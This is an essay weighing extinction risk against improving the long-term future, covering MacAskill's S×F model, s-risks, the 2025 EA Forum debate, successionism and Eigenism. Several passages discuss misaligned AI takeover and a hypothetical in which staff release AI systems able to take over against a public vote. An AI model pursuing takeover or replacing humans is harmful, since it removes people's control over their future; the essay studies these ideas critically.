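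Some work that serves both aims may create another danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AI that reliably pursued human goals would give whoever controlled it unparalleled power. Humanity would survive, but nearly everyone would lose their say. Bales would not call this disenfranchisement, since humans would still be shaping civilisation. At the February summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing this kind of human takeover, while respondents on average slightly favoured fewer resources for preventing misaligned AI takeover. A commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested that a human takeover could make an AI takeover easier, because a dictator might give an AI more control to stay in power.

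The two aims conflict most clearly when a project would make takeovers less deadly but no less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a misaligned takeover and, as Greenblatt estimates, a quarter of takeovers end in extinction. One project would lower the chance of takeover to 9%, which would cut the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. Another would leave the chance of takeover at 10% but make AIs more likely to spare people, so that only a fifth of takeovers end in extinction. That would cut the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points, so someone trying only to prevent extinction would choose the second project.

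Assuming extinction leaves nothing of value, the mercy project does more good than the prevention project only if a future under the AI's control would be worth over 80% as much as the future people could otherwise have had. At 5%, the prevention project does nearly 40 times as much good. The prevention project also does better if only deaths among the 8 billion people now alive are counted. On Greenblatt's figures, the prevention project would save about 40 million lives in expectation and the mercy project about 26 million, because many people would still die in the takeovers that humanity survived.

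## A future in which humanity survives but things go poorly or badly

People who keep control of their future may still waste it or fill it with misery. Suppose the foundation director again has $100 million and must choose between two grants. The survival grant would make an existential catastrophe this century slightly less likely. The flourishing grant would not change that risk, but would make the future slightly better if humanity avoids such a catastrophe. It might fund research on how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power permanently, or on which rights AI systems should have if they turn out to be conscious.

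MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, compares these two kinds of work by treating the expected value of the future as a product:

value = S × F

S is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, so the risk of a takeover like the one in 2040 lowers S even if everyone would live through it.

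Eliminating the risk would raise S to 1 and gain (1 − S) × F. Making the future as good as possible would raise F to 1 and gain S × (1 − F). The shortfall in F is therefore larger than the shortfall in S by a factor of

S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F]

MacAskill's own views are close to S = 0.8 and F = 0.1. At those values, the shortfall in F accounts for 36 times as much lost value as the shortfall in S. The ratio rises steeply for people who are more confident of survival and more pessimistic about what follows.

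| S | F | Gain from eliminating the risk | Gain from the best possible future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

No grant could do either of these things, so the director needs to know what a small change is worth. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising F by one point adds 0.008. The survival grant is better only if it raises S by more than eight times as many points as the flourishing grant raises F. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction.

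In the footnotes to the forum copy of *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill adds an argument that he credits to Trammell. A world that would have destroyed itself without help is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average if somebody saves it. If F is 10% in general but only 5% in the worlds that need saving, eliminating the risk gains 0.01 instead of 0.02, and the ratio doubles to 72. The correction would be smaller if the danger came mostly from bad luck, such as an AI system failing unforeseeably.

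### How far a good future might fall short

MacAskill says that people asked to imagine utopia might describe a society like ours, without its worst flaws and with plenty of what we already want. He thinks the step from today's world to that utopia could be tiny compared with the step from there to the best futures we could reach. He and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on two essays in the series, argue that the best futures are a narrow target and that future people are unlikely to home in on it.

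Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who works for Forethought, argues in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* that the target might be narrow because humanity would have to answer every important moral question correctly. For example, it might fill the galaxy with digital minds and ignore their suffering, or build a civilisation around satisfying people's preferences when there is more to a good life than that. If there were ten such questions and humanity had an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it would have only about an 11% chance of getting them all right.

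Advanced AI might be much better than people at moral philosophy, but people might not listen to it. Bentham's Bulldog observes that nobody consulted moral philosophers before building the first factory farm. He puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten.

He also offers a simple model in which humanity has a 10% chance of dying out. If it survives, it has a 10% chance of a near-best future and otherwise gets one that is 1% as good. He says the risk of extinction is then as bad as a 1.9% fall in the odds of a near-best future. His figures imply a fall of about 1.2 percentage points instead, which strengthens his argument.

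A very low F usually depends on the assumption that twice as many happy people are twice as good. MacAskill himself has doubts about this. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagined a large, free and very happy population that has ended war and restored nature, but stays in the solar system until the Sun makes it uninhabitable in about five billion years. Civilisation could eventually reach some 10^22 stars. If value grows in proportion to size, this happy future is worth less than one part in 10^22 of the best one, and it would be right to give it up for a one in 10^22 chance of an ideal society around every one of those stars, with extinction otherwise. MacAskill calls that "wild". He is also reluctant to accept a 90% chance of extinction in exchange for a 10% chance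 of the same happy society at 20 times the size.

Bostrom's argument for putting extinction first depends on the same assumption. A director who accepts the assumption has reason to think that extinction would be astronomically bad, but also that a peaceful humanity living around one star would have missed nearly all the value it could have achieved. If she rejects the assumption, she might put F at 0.9. With S at 0.8, the ratio falls to 0.44, so the danger to survival is more than twice as large a problem as the shortfall afterwards. Extinction would no longer be an astronomical loss, though the loss could still be far greater than everything of value in the present century. MacAskill thinks that theories on which extra people add less and less value also have serious problems, and he has no theory he is happy with.

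### Whether anyone can improve the far future

MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view. He thinks flourishing is a larger and more neglected problem than survival, but probably harder to make progress on, so he says only that the two are of broadly similar priority.

Bentham's Bulldog lists some things people could do now. Countries could put expiry dates on agreements that AI systems will enforce, so that today's priorities do not bind people forever. Governments could reserve some of the resources in space for especially valuable purposes, or slow the development of advanced AI in autocracies by blocking sales of computer chips to them. He would not be surprised if a concerted research effort raised the odds of a near-best future by a few percentage points. That is a guess about a field with, by his count, only about ten people. If it is even roughly right,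 then in his model the effort would be worth more than eliminating the risk of extinction.

In the symposium, MacAskill argued that the world will probably spend much more on survival as the dangers become obvious. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Hardly anyone has a similar interest in how people use distant galaxies. Tremlett, who hosted the discussion, doubted the calculation because agencies use the $10 million figure to choose between much smaller projects, and it does not show what the government would spend.

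MacAskill's better argument draws on the history of work on AI takeover. About a decade earlier, he was very sceptical that anyone could do much about takeover, and there were almost no organisations to fund. Research and new institutions changed that, and he thinks the same could happen with work on flourishing. But people who worked on takeover had the advantage of agreeing about what they were trying to prevent.

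Tyler John, another participant, described attempts to steer the long-term future as, roughly, long-term power grabs by people with particular values. He called this description cynical and oversimplified but said it was more or less his own view. One voter in the forum's debate similarly argued that if utilitarians secured an extra 5% of the universe for their aims, everyone else would have 5% less. Another said that visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now.

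MacAskill answers this worry with what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can find its own way to a near-best future. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions carefully while keeping many options open. The director can fund work toward viatopia without knowing what the best future looks like. Her two grants would also differ less, since low existential risk is part of the goal.

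Improvements to values and institutions may not last. Hutchinson thinks the effects of most actions fade, often within years and especially over centuries, whereas preventing extinction seems to change the future indefinitely. Mogensen made the same point in the symposium. Extinction is permanent, and so is survival if the time of perils hypothesis is true, but later generations can undo other changes unless something locks them in.

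Suppose that each of the director's grants would raise its number by a tenth of a percentage point. The survival grant gains 0.0001. The flourishing grant gains 0.0008 if the improvement lasts, but if the chance of that is one in ten, its expected gain is only 0.00008. With these figures, the flourishing grant gains more than the survival grant in expectation only if its improvement has more than a one in eight chance of lasting.

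MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. AI could enforce a constitution or keep a ruler alive forever, and whoever first settled a star system might be able to defend it indefinitely. A change made today could also influence a later decision that becomes permanent. For example, a law on the rights of digital minds might influence who gets to govern in space. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he had not thought about it much. Hutchinson accepts that dictatorships have often ended with the dictator's death and that AI could change this. But she adds that new technology has also tended to upset the balance of power, and she expects a lot of it.

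Ben Millwood, commenting on Hutchinson's post, argued that the case for treating extinction as special may undermine itself. It depends on humanity becoming very safe later, and people who expect this often point to settlement in space. But if scattered colonies can protect the human race from any single disaster, they may also protect its ideas and social structures. Institutions still might not last as long as the species, since colonies could survive while their politics changed completely. But a director who assumes that space will make humanity almost indestructible should also ask what else it would preserve.

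### The Existential Choices debate

Users of the EA Forum debated the choice between survival and a better future during *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025. They marked how far they agreed that one more talented person, or a funder with no prior preference, would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by making futures in which we survive more valuable. "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI.

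The organisers' round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image, with no totals in the text. Any total would be hard to interpret because of how "our" was defined. MacAskill pointed out that, under that definition, it would not count as extinction if an AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation. Someone whose only aim was to stop superintelligence from killing humanity should therefore have voted against the statement. He expected few people who understood the question to vote for it.

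In *Discussion Thread*, where voters explained their positions, one voter who agreed fairly strongly with the statement said he had ignored the definition of extinction. The organisers considered changing the definition to include a takeover by an AI without consciousness or moral value. Another participant objected that this would build a moral judgement into the question, and asked what would happen if some small part of the AI had moral value.

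Estimates of the danger varied just as much. Moorhouse thought extinction on the forum's definition was much less than 1% likely this century. MacAskill gave roughly 1% to 5% for an event that killed humans and most other mammals, after which no technological species ever evolved on Earth, somewhat higher than the under 1% he gave for a similar event in 2026. Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the main danger, partly because he doubted that evolution would produce anything like human culture again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought there was about a 90% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out the biosphere this century without a well-enforced worldwide ban. He did not expect that superintelligence to matter morally.

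Many voters who favoured preventing extinction said they did not know how to improve the far future. Some added that most moral views support preventing extinction, whereas people disagree about what would make the future better. Some voters on the other side thought work on the quality of the future was far more neglected, and others doubted that the future would be good at all. Several of these doubters cited factory farming, and one wrote that, from a battery hen's perspective, it would have been much better if its distant ancestors had died out before people domesticated them.

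One participant thought the forum should not have held the debate. He said that few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims, and that arguing in public about trade-offs between extinction and other concerns would alienate potential allies. His first point holds for much work on AI, including both grants if a stable political order would also make a disaster less likely. It holds less well for stockpiling protective equipment against engineered diseases or for research on the rights of digital minds.

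### What changed by 2026

In a May 2026 post, Hutchinson wrote that longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, had very often focused on human extinction a decade earlier. She said they now worried much more about extreme concentration of power and other dangers short of extinction.

She gave three developments that could justify the change. First, AI systems understand what people want better than many had expected, which makes an AI with wholly alien goals seem less likely, and more researchers now work on the problem. Second, AI has advanced continuously and at a medium-fast pace, so ambitious people have time to plan how to control superintelligence, but governments may not have enough time to stop them. Third, the US government seems more hostile to AI safety laws, and less respectful of the separation of powers, than she would have expected by now.

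Hutchinson also suspected that some causes of the shift were poor reasons for it. Upheaval on OpenAI's board had made AI companies' pursuit of power vivid, even to people who should already have expected it. Political division in the US had made defending democracy feel urgent. Many potential allies find a seizure of power easier to believe in than extinction, which encourages people to emphasise it. She worried that she was partly deferring to the mood around her. She ended up giving somewhat more priority to dangers short of extinction, but remained unsure that they were comparable to extinction.

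Other readers questioned whether the change was as large as it seemed. Tobias Häberli agreed that there had been a change over the previous two years, but thought people had focused unusually heavily on extinction just before then. He remembered more talk of positive visions of the future a decade ago. Millwood suggested that people had started with a simple story about an all-powerful AI and gradually added other ways for things to go wrong.

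MacAskill thought the movement was partly correcting an imbalance. By his estimate, AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from these communities, adjusted for quality, as preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. He also shared the results of a survey he ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. Sixteen attendees ranked nine causes by where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. The combined ranking was:

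| Rank | Cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
| 3 (tied) | AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tied) | Governance after the arrival of artificial general intelligence |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate) |
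| 9 | Space governance |

MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that respondents were probably not typical of the attendees. The question was also about where one extra person should work, so someone who thought misaligned AI was the greater danger could still have ranked concentration of power first because so few people work on it. The survey is weak evidence that some specialists no longer put extinction first when deciding where the next person should work, and it doesn't show how bad they think extinction would be.

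### When survival makes things worse in expectation

So far, F has been positive. If it is negative, S × F falls as S rises, so the survival grant makes the future worse in expectation even if it raises S as intended.

F could be negative because of s-risks, the risks of futures with severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Such a future could also contain many good lives. For example, a rich civilisation might treat its citizens very well but create trillions of digital minds to do its work, and never find out that those minds were in agony.

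Score the best feasible future as 100 and extinction as 0. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a 1% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, and otherwise gets a future worth 10. If suffering and happiness count equally,

F = 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9

Many people think suffering matters more than happiness, and in draft work MacAskill estimates that it should get roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight. With a weight of 10, the terrible future scores −1,000 and F is 9.9 − 10, or −0.1. The table shows F for other chances and weights.

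| Chance of an s-risk future if humanity survives | Equal weight | Suffering counts 4 times as much | Suffering counts 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 5.9 | −0.1 |
| 2% | 7.8 | 1.8 | −10.2 |
| 5% | 4.5 | −10.5 | −40.5 |

If the chance of the terrible future is 2% and suffering counts ten times as much, raising S from 80% to 81% lowers expected value by about 0.1, while halving the chance of that future raises it by about 8. In that case, the director should look for a grant that makes s-risks less likely, whatever its effect on survival.

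The table's values depend heavily on how bad the terrible future is. A future with a hundredth as much suffering as the best future has happiness would still be an s-risk, but giving it a 5% chance and tenfold weight would still leave F at 9. MacAskill expects people to miss chances to do good more often than they create terrible things, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He therefore suspects that work on improving good futures usually deserves higher priority, though he is far from certain.

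Suffering-focused views can go further than a weight of 10. On some of them, creating happy lives has no moral importance, or no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. If happy futures score zero, any chance of a terrible one makes F negative.

None of this justifies causing extinction. The model leaves out the deaths of the eight billion people now alive, and most moral views forbid killing people to spare others who do not yet exist. Those deaths are also a reason to fund the survival grant, and a director with special obligations to living people may find that reason decisive when F is only slightly below zero.

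### Victims who never agreed to the risk

Adding up value in this way lets happiness in one possible future offset suffering in another. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that this overlooks who bears the risk. He thinks it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent when someone else would get the benefit and it is a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not relieve anything bad.

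One of his examples is a driver who speeds to hospital with an injured passenger. Speeding slightly endangers pedestrians, but it seems justified if it saves the passenger from chronic pain. It would not be justified if its only purpose were to make someone's pleasure more intense.

Knutsson thinks that working towards a vast and happy future is more like speeding for pleasure than like having risky surgery. The victims of a terrible future cannot consent, since they do not exist yet. They also could not have gained from the gamble, as a surgery patient could, because the happy people in a good future would be different individuals.

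His practical conclusion is milder. He would treat the deaths in an extinction like any other involuntary deaths, and he supports ways to prevent extinction that also reduce the risk of extreme suffering, or at least do not increase it. His examples include AI safety measures that guard against s-risks and efforts to prevent great wars. He also suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences, which would relieve suffering now and might discourage later wars.

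The argument is strongest against a plan to fill the galaxy with happy people for its own sake. It is weaker against the survival grant, because saving eight billion people from violent death is much like driving an injured passenger to hospital. Knutsson could reply that the people the grant puts at risk, who correspond to the pedestrians, might number in the trillions and face something worse than death.

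His principle also applies to having children, since every child faces some risk of extreme suffering and cannot agree to it in advance. Knutsson accepts part of this, noting that not creating someone is an exceptionally effective way to spare them disaster. Most parents would say that the chance of a good life makes the risk acceptable, and if they are right about one child, it is not obvious why they would be wrong about the next million generations. They could still object to a project that made a terrible future more likely than it had to be.

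### Why survival may still be good in expectation

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, asked whether a future with humanity would be better than one without it. They first modelled a future in which today's world, with its people, farmed animals and wild animals, spreads into space. This future was good if they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, and bad if they weighted it by the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth as much under the first method and a thousandth as much under the second, so under the second the suffering of vast numbers of small animals can outweigh human happiness. Other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result.

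Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what future people will want. Future people might want what we would value after long and careful reflection, or things that we would then consider neutral. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future people are very unlikely to want exactly what we would then consider bad, because there are so many other things to want. Some may use their technology to create happiness on purpose, and far fewer will use it to create misery on purpose.

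This is a good reason to expect more deliberate good than deliberate evil, but much of the worst suffering today is not deliberate. Farmers keep hens in cages to produce cheap eggs, and gain nothing from the hens' pain itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise that indifference could have terrible side effects, especially if people create huge numbers of digital minds as tools. But they argue that even a little concern for those minds could do much to prevent this, since their designers would probably prefer them to be happy. They conclude that spreading through space would be bad in expectation only on views that put relatively strong emphasis on avoiding suffering.

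They also question whether extinction should be valued at zero. Another species, aliens or an AI that people had built might settle the galaxy instead, and such a civilisation would probably share fewer of our values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine Ana, a pessimist, and Chris, an optimist. Ana expects a future with humanity to be worth −10 and one with a replacement to be worth −30. If extinction has a 40% chance of leading to a replacement, it is worth −12, so she should want humanity to survive. Chris expects +10 from humanity and +5 from a replacement, so at the same odds extinction is worth 2, and survival is better by 8 rather than 10. The possibility of a replacement can therefore change a pessimist's mind, unless she expects the galaxy to stay empty, but it makes only a modest difference to an optimist.

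Another common argument is that survival keeps options open. If later generations discover that spreading through space would do more harm than good, they can decide against it, or even choose to have no successors, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Our descendants may well know more than we do and reason better.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option value is small. To use the option, future people would have to recognise the harm, care enough to give up the gains from expansion, and coordinate well enough to stop every group that still wanted to expand. People that wise and unselfish would probably have settled space humanely anyway. Indifferent or malicious agents are likely to control the worst futures, and they would not stop. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future whose value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option added only 0.07.

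In the example with a 2% chance of a terrible future and tenfold weight on suffering, F depends on who would cause the suffering. If all of it would come from a ruler who does not care about digital minds, the option to stop adds no value and F stays at −10.2. If half of it would come from well-meaning people who would notice their mistake in time and stop, F rises to about −0.2, even if stopping leaves them with a future with zero value.

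*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* concludes that some resources should go towards preventing the worst outcomes in advance, but explicitly rejects raising extinction risk. For the director, this favours a grant that would make it harder for such a ruler to take power, or make people more likely to notice when the minds they create are suffering. Such a grant would do good whether F is currently above or below zero, and the more it raised F, the more reason she would have to fund survival as well.

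## Replacement of humanity by AI systems

Suppose that by 2200 humans have died out and a trillion AI systems live on. The AI systems are conscious, have friends, write music and do physics, and each has a life as good as a happy person's today. Humans died out without violence, as people had fewer and fewer children and the last of them died of old age.

Humans go extinct in this case, but on the total view the future may lose very little of its value. If a future with humans would have been worth 100 and the AI civilisation is worth 95, replacement destroys only 5% of the future's value, far too little to count as an existential catastrophe on Greaves's test. If the AI civilisation is worth 150, replacement is an improvement.

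A director who wants to maximise expected value may therefore fund different work from one who wants to maximise the chance that humans survive. Suppose one project would lower the chance of this kind of replacement by ten percentage points, and another would lower the chance of a disaster that leaves neither people nor AI systems by one point. If a future with humans is worth 100, the AI civilisation is worth 95 and an empty future is worth 0, the first project gains 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, and the second gains 0.01 × 100, or 1. The director maximising expected value would fund the work on the disaster, while the other would fund the work on replacement because it raises the chance of human survival by ten times as much.

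According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", meaning threats to all intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", meaning threats to humans.

### From impartiality to replacement

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay from September 2026, argues that total utilitarianism, a moral theory popular at AI companies, could lead to human extinction. Under this theory, people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing in total. The same amount of wellbeing counts equally whoever has it, so family and species don't matter in themselves. If AI systems can feel pleasure and pain, their wellbeing counts as much as ours. If they can also get far more wellbeing out of the same resources, the total is highest when they have all the resources and humans have none.

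In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in detail for the claim about resources. They imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, and so experience thousands of years in one. Their pleasures might be more intense too, because their designers would not have to copy the balance of pain and pleasure that evolution gave animals. Evolution probably made pains stronger than pleasures, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them much.

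Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary". *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that they define it as an individual, but count the number of digital minds as one reason to expect super-beneficiaries. This matters to contractualists, who compare individuals' complaints one by one. They might give way to a single being with an enormous amount at stake, but not to a trillion beings who each have less at stake than a human does.

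Shulman and Bostrom accept that on a simple utilitarian view, if super-beneficiaries existed and everyone complied with the theory, we should give them everything and "let humanity perish" once we were no longer useful. They instead prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be over 90% as good as humans having everything, because the economy would be so much larger.

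AI Frontiers describes the human share as a terrarium, which is misleading. If civilisation eventually reached 10^22 stars, a 0.01% share would be 10^18 stars, or more than 100 million for each person now alive.

Shulman and Bostrom regard the stability of the bargain as a greater challenge than the size of the human share. On Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 possible lives, that share could support something like 10^48 digital ones, so a strict utilitarian who was certain of getting away with it would take it back. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold the bargain, and they ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to consent to it. They tentatively answer that designers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good consequences.

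### What utilitarians would do

AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it discusses would endorse human extinction. It warns that nobody can control the future precisely, so people may have to choose between securing human survival and preserving the chance of an enormously happy AI civilisation. In its example, the public votes to keep humans in control of AI. Some utilitarians think this locks in a future that wastes most of its potential, so they release AI systems capable of taking over, even though humans might die out as a result.

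It is easy to find numbers for which releasing the systems has the higher expected value. Suppose that the future under human control is worth 10, and that releasing the systems has a 50% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 50% chance of ending everything. Releasing them then has an expected value of 50. A strict maximiser would release them even if the chance of ending everything were 85%. The figure of 10 is not outlandish, since MacAskill thinks a surviving civilisation would achieve only about a tenth of what it could.

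But MacAskill himself is reluctant to risk extinction for the sake of a much larger happy society, even when the total view favours the bet. People can find utilitarianism more convincing than any other theory and still refuse such bets. The danger from utilitarians at AI companies depends on how many of them would accept one, and AI Frontiers has no evidence about that.

A utilitarian can also object that utilitarianism doesn't support releasing the systems. Nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, and if they aren't, replacing humans with them would destroy everything of value. By Bostrom's reasoning about delay, spending a thousand years finding out would use up only a millionth of a billion-year future. Releasing the systems against a democratic decision would also give other people, including those with much worse values, less reason to respect such decisions.

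These replies count against replacing humans only while further research could teach us more. After that, a strict maximiser would have to decide despite any remaining doubt. If digital minds got 120 times as much wellbeing from the same energy, she would favour them over people as long as the chance that they were conscious was above 1 in 120. The replies are also weaker if the vote could never be reversed, because waiting would then mean losing the alternative for good.

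AI Frontiers cites two writers as evidence that utilitarians want to hand control to AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions, but only once they are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. As AI Frontiers acknowledges, he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy. Neither writer called for human extinction, but people who gave AI systems that much power might find it hard to take back.

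The essay concludes that Americans should treat utilitarian influence in the AI industry as a severe insider threat, and that the government might eventually block it. A rule preventing any small group of employees from releasing a powerful system would guard against the same danger without requiring anyone to investigate employees' moral beliefs, and it would also stop people with other motives.

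### People who welcome successors

Successionism is the belief that AI systems should replace humans. Some successionists are not utilitarians. For example, AI Frontiers describes accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use, and who often appeal to evolution.

The best-known successionist is probably Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. AI Frontiers quotes him as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist succession". When asked about AI causing human extinction, he said it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Someone could accept that conditional and still be confident that humans aren't holding the universe back. Inevitability also gives us little reason to welcome succession, because death is inevitable too, and doctors still try to postpone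 it.

Torres collected similar statements in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. In 1989, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he had cheerfully concluded that humanity was in its last century, and he suggested ways to speed up the process. Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement called effective accelerationism, agreed that the consciousness he wants to preserve need not be human. But the investor Garry Tan, who also supports the movement, says it is not about replacing humans with robots, and one of its newsletters calls human flourishing a core value. Torres suspects that such denials are marketing. That may be true, but the movement is loose, and its supporters may also disagree with each other.

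In 2017, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that if we could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they could have the planet's resources. AI Frontiers is therefore right that concern for wellbeing can lead a serious thinker to this conclusion.

It is unclear how many people in the AI industry agree. Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who co-wrote the scenario about solar panels covering farmland, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival and that we should accept extinction, which most species eventually face. He estimates that about 10% are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. AI Frontiers treats the 10% as utilitarians and concludes that they are the greater threat.

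These numbers are one person's impressions. In 2024, Critch wrote that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seemed to him to be okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who may not be typical of the field. If the 5% and the 10% are different people, they total 15%, which is above his earlier range.

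The 10% also don't have to be utilitarians. Someone might consider AI morally superior because it is less cruel than people, without wanting to maximise anything. The motives Critch has come across include anger at what humans have done to the environment, a feeling that AI systems are our children, and romantic attachment to an AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas spread partly because they make the prospect of being replaced less distressing. That might explain why people believe them, but it doesn't show that the ideas are wrong.

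### Caring more about those we are connected to

AI Frontiers recommends a different theory, called Eigenism, which Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposed for both humans and AI systems. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. On his theory, people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. A parent may save her own child before two strangers, but the strangers still count for something. An agent should maximise

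S = Σ c × w

where w is a being's wellbeing and c is its connection to the agent. Hendrycks measures c by how much of the agent's "pattern" the being carries, meaning roughly the memories, values and relationships that make the agent who she is. If several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they divide the credit for it. A government should use the pattern of its whole community.

In a hypothetical community of four people, each person has a wellbeing of 10, and the community's pattern is half general knowledge and half local history. Each person carries the whole pattern, so each has a connection of 1/4, and the community scores 10. If 12 AI systems join, each with a wellbeing of 1, and share the general knowledge but not the history, the credit for general knowledge is split 16 ways. The people then contribute 6.25 and the AI systems about 0.4, so the score falls to 6.6, even though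 total wellbeing rises from 40 to 52. Hendrycks uses this effect to explain why we shouldn't replace a billion joyful humans with a hundred trillion AI systems whose lives are barely worth living.

But the same division of credit makes some terrible additions look good. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Bentham's Bulldog imagines a world in which everyone is extremely miserable and somebody creates many more people who are slightly less miserable. If the four people in the community have a wellbeing of −10 and the 12 AI systems have −1, adding the AI systems raises the score from −10 to −6.6, so creating 12 miserable beings would count as a large improvement.

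Eigenism also gives humans less protection than AI Frontiers suggests, because the AI systems it warns about would be blissful. Suppose the 12 AI systems have a wellbeing of 60 instead of 1. If the four people live alongside them, the score is about 29. If the people die out, their local history is lost, but the AI systems get all the credit for general knowledge, and the score is 30. An Eigenist should then prefer that the people die out. If the AI systems shared less of the pattern, they would have to be happier for extinction to score higher, but if they shared any of it, some level of happiness would be enough.

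Shulman and Bostrom anticipated a related difficulty. They noted that a principle of favouring members of our own communities would not exclude AI systems that work as our advisers or assistants, and that we might be closer to these systems than to strangers on the other side of the world. Hendrycks accepts that AI systems can become part of a community in this way, but he wants to restrict their autonomy until they do.

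### What has to continue

Someone who opposes replacement even by happy AI systems that remember us has to explain what would be missing. Finneron-Burns considers defining humanity by its abilities and achievements, such as reason, art, science and flourishing lives, instead of by its biology. On that definition, AI systems could carry humanity on without us. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

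Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity needs both human bodies and these abilities and achievements. The table compares the three definitions.

| What happens | Humanity is the living members of our species | Humanity is reason, culture and flourishing in any body | Humanity is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason | Continues | Ends | Ends |
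| Every human life becomes wretched | Continues | Ends | Ends |
| Flourishing AI systems replace all humans | Ends | Continues | Ends |

She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why bodies matter. It can matter to us whether humans or machines write the symphonies, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

Kinship is a good reason to want humans to survive, but it is a weaker reason for her further claim that, if humans die out, it would be no better for other intelligent life to continue than for none to remain. A mother can love her own children most and still be glad that her neighbours' children will outlive them.

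Her definition also has the odd implication that humanity would end if everyone chose to move their minds onto computers, even if their memories, values and consciousness stayed intact and nobody thought that they had died. Anyone who wants to conserve humanity for its own sake, as Frick does, has to decide whether that would be a loss.

### When a superintelligence is the cause

In the 2200 case, people die out peacefully, but Torres (2025) asks what would be bad about a superintelligence causing our extinction. The answer depends partly on what counts as human. Greaves and MacAskill have used "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. If a superintelligence of that kind killed every member of our species, "humanity" in this sense would survive. Torres says this would be more like genocide than like the killing of everyone.

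Torres then supposes that the superintelligence has no moral value and considers different ways it might end humanity. If it used good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, people would disagree about the result as they do about any other case of voluntary childlessness. If it killed everyone instantly and painlessly, defenders of the equivalence view would have to decide whether death can harm someone who is unaware that it is coming.

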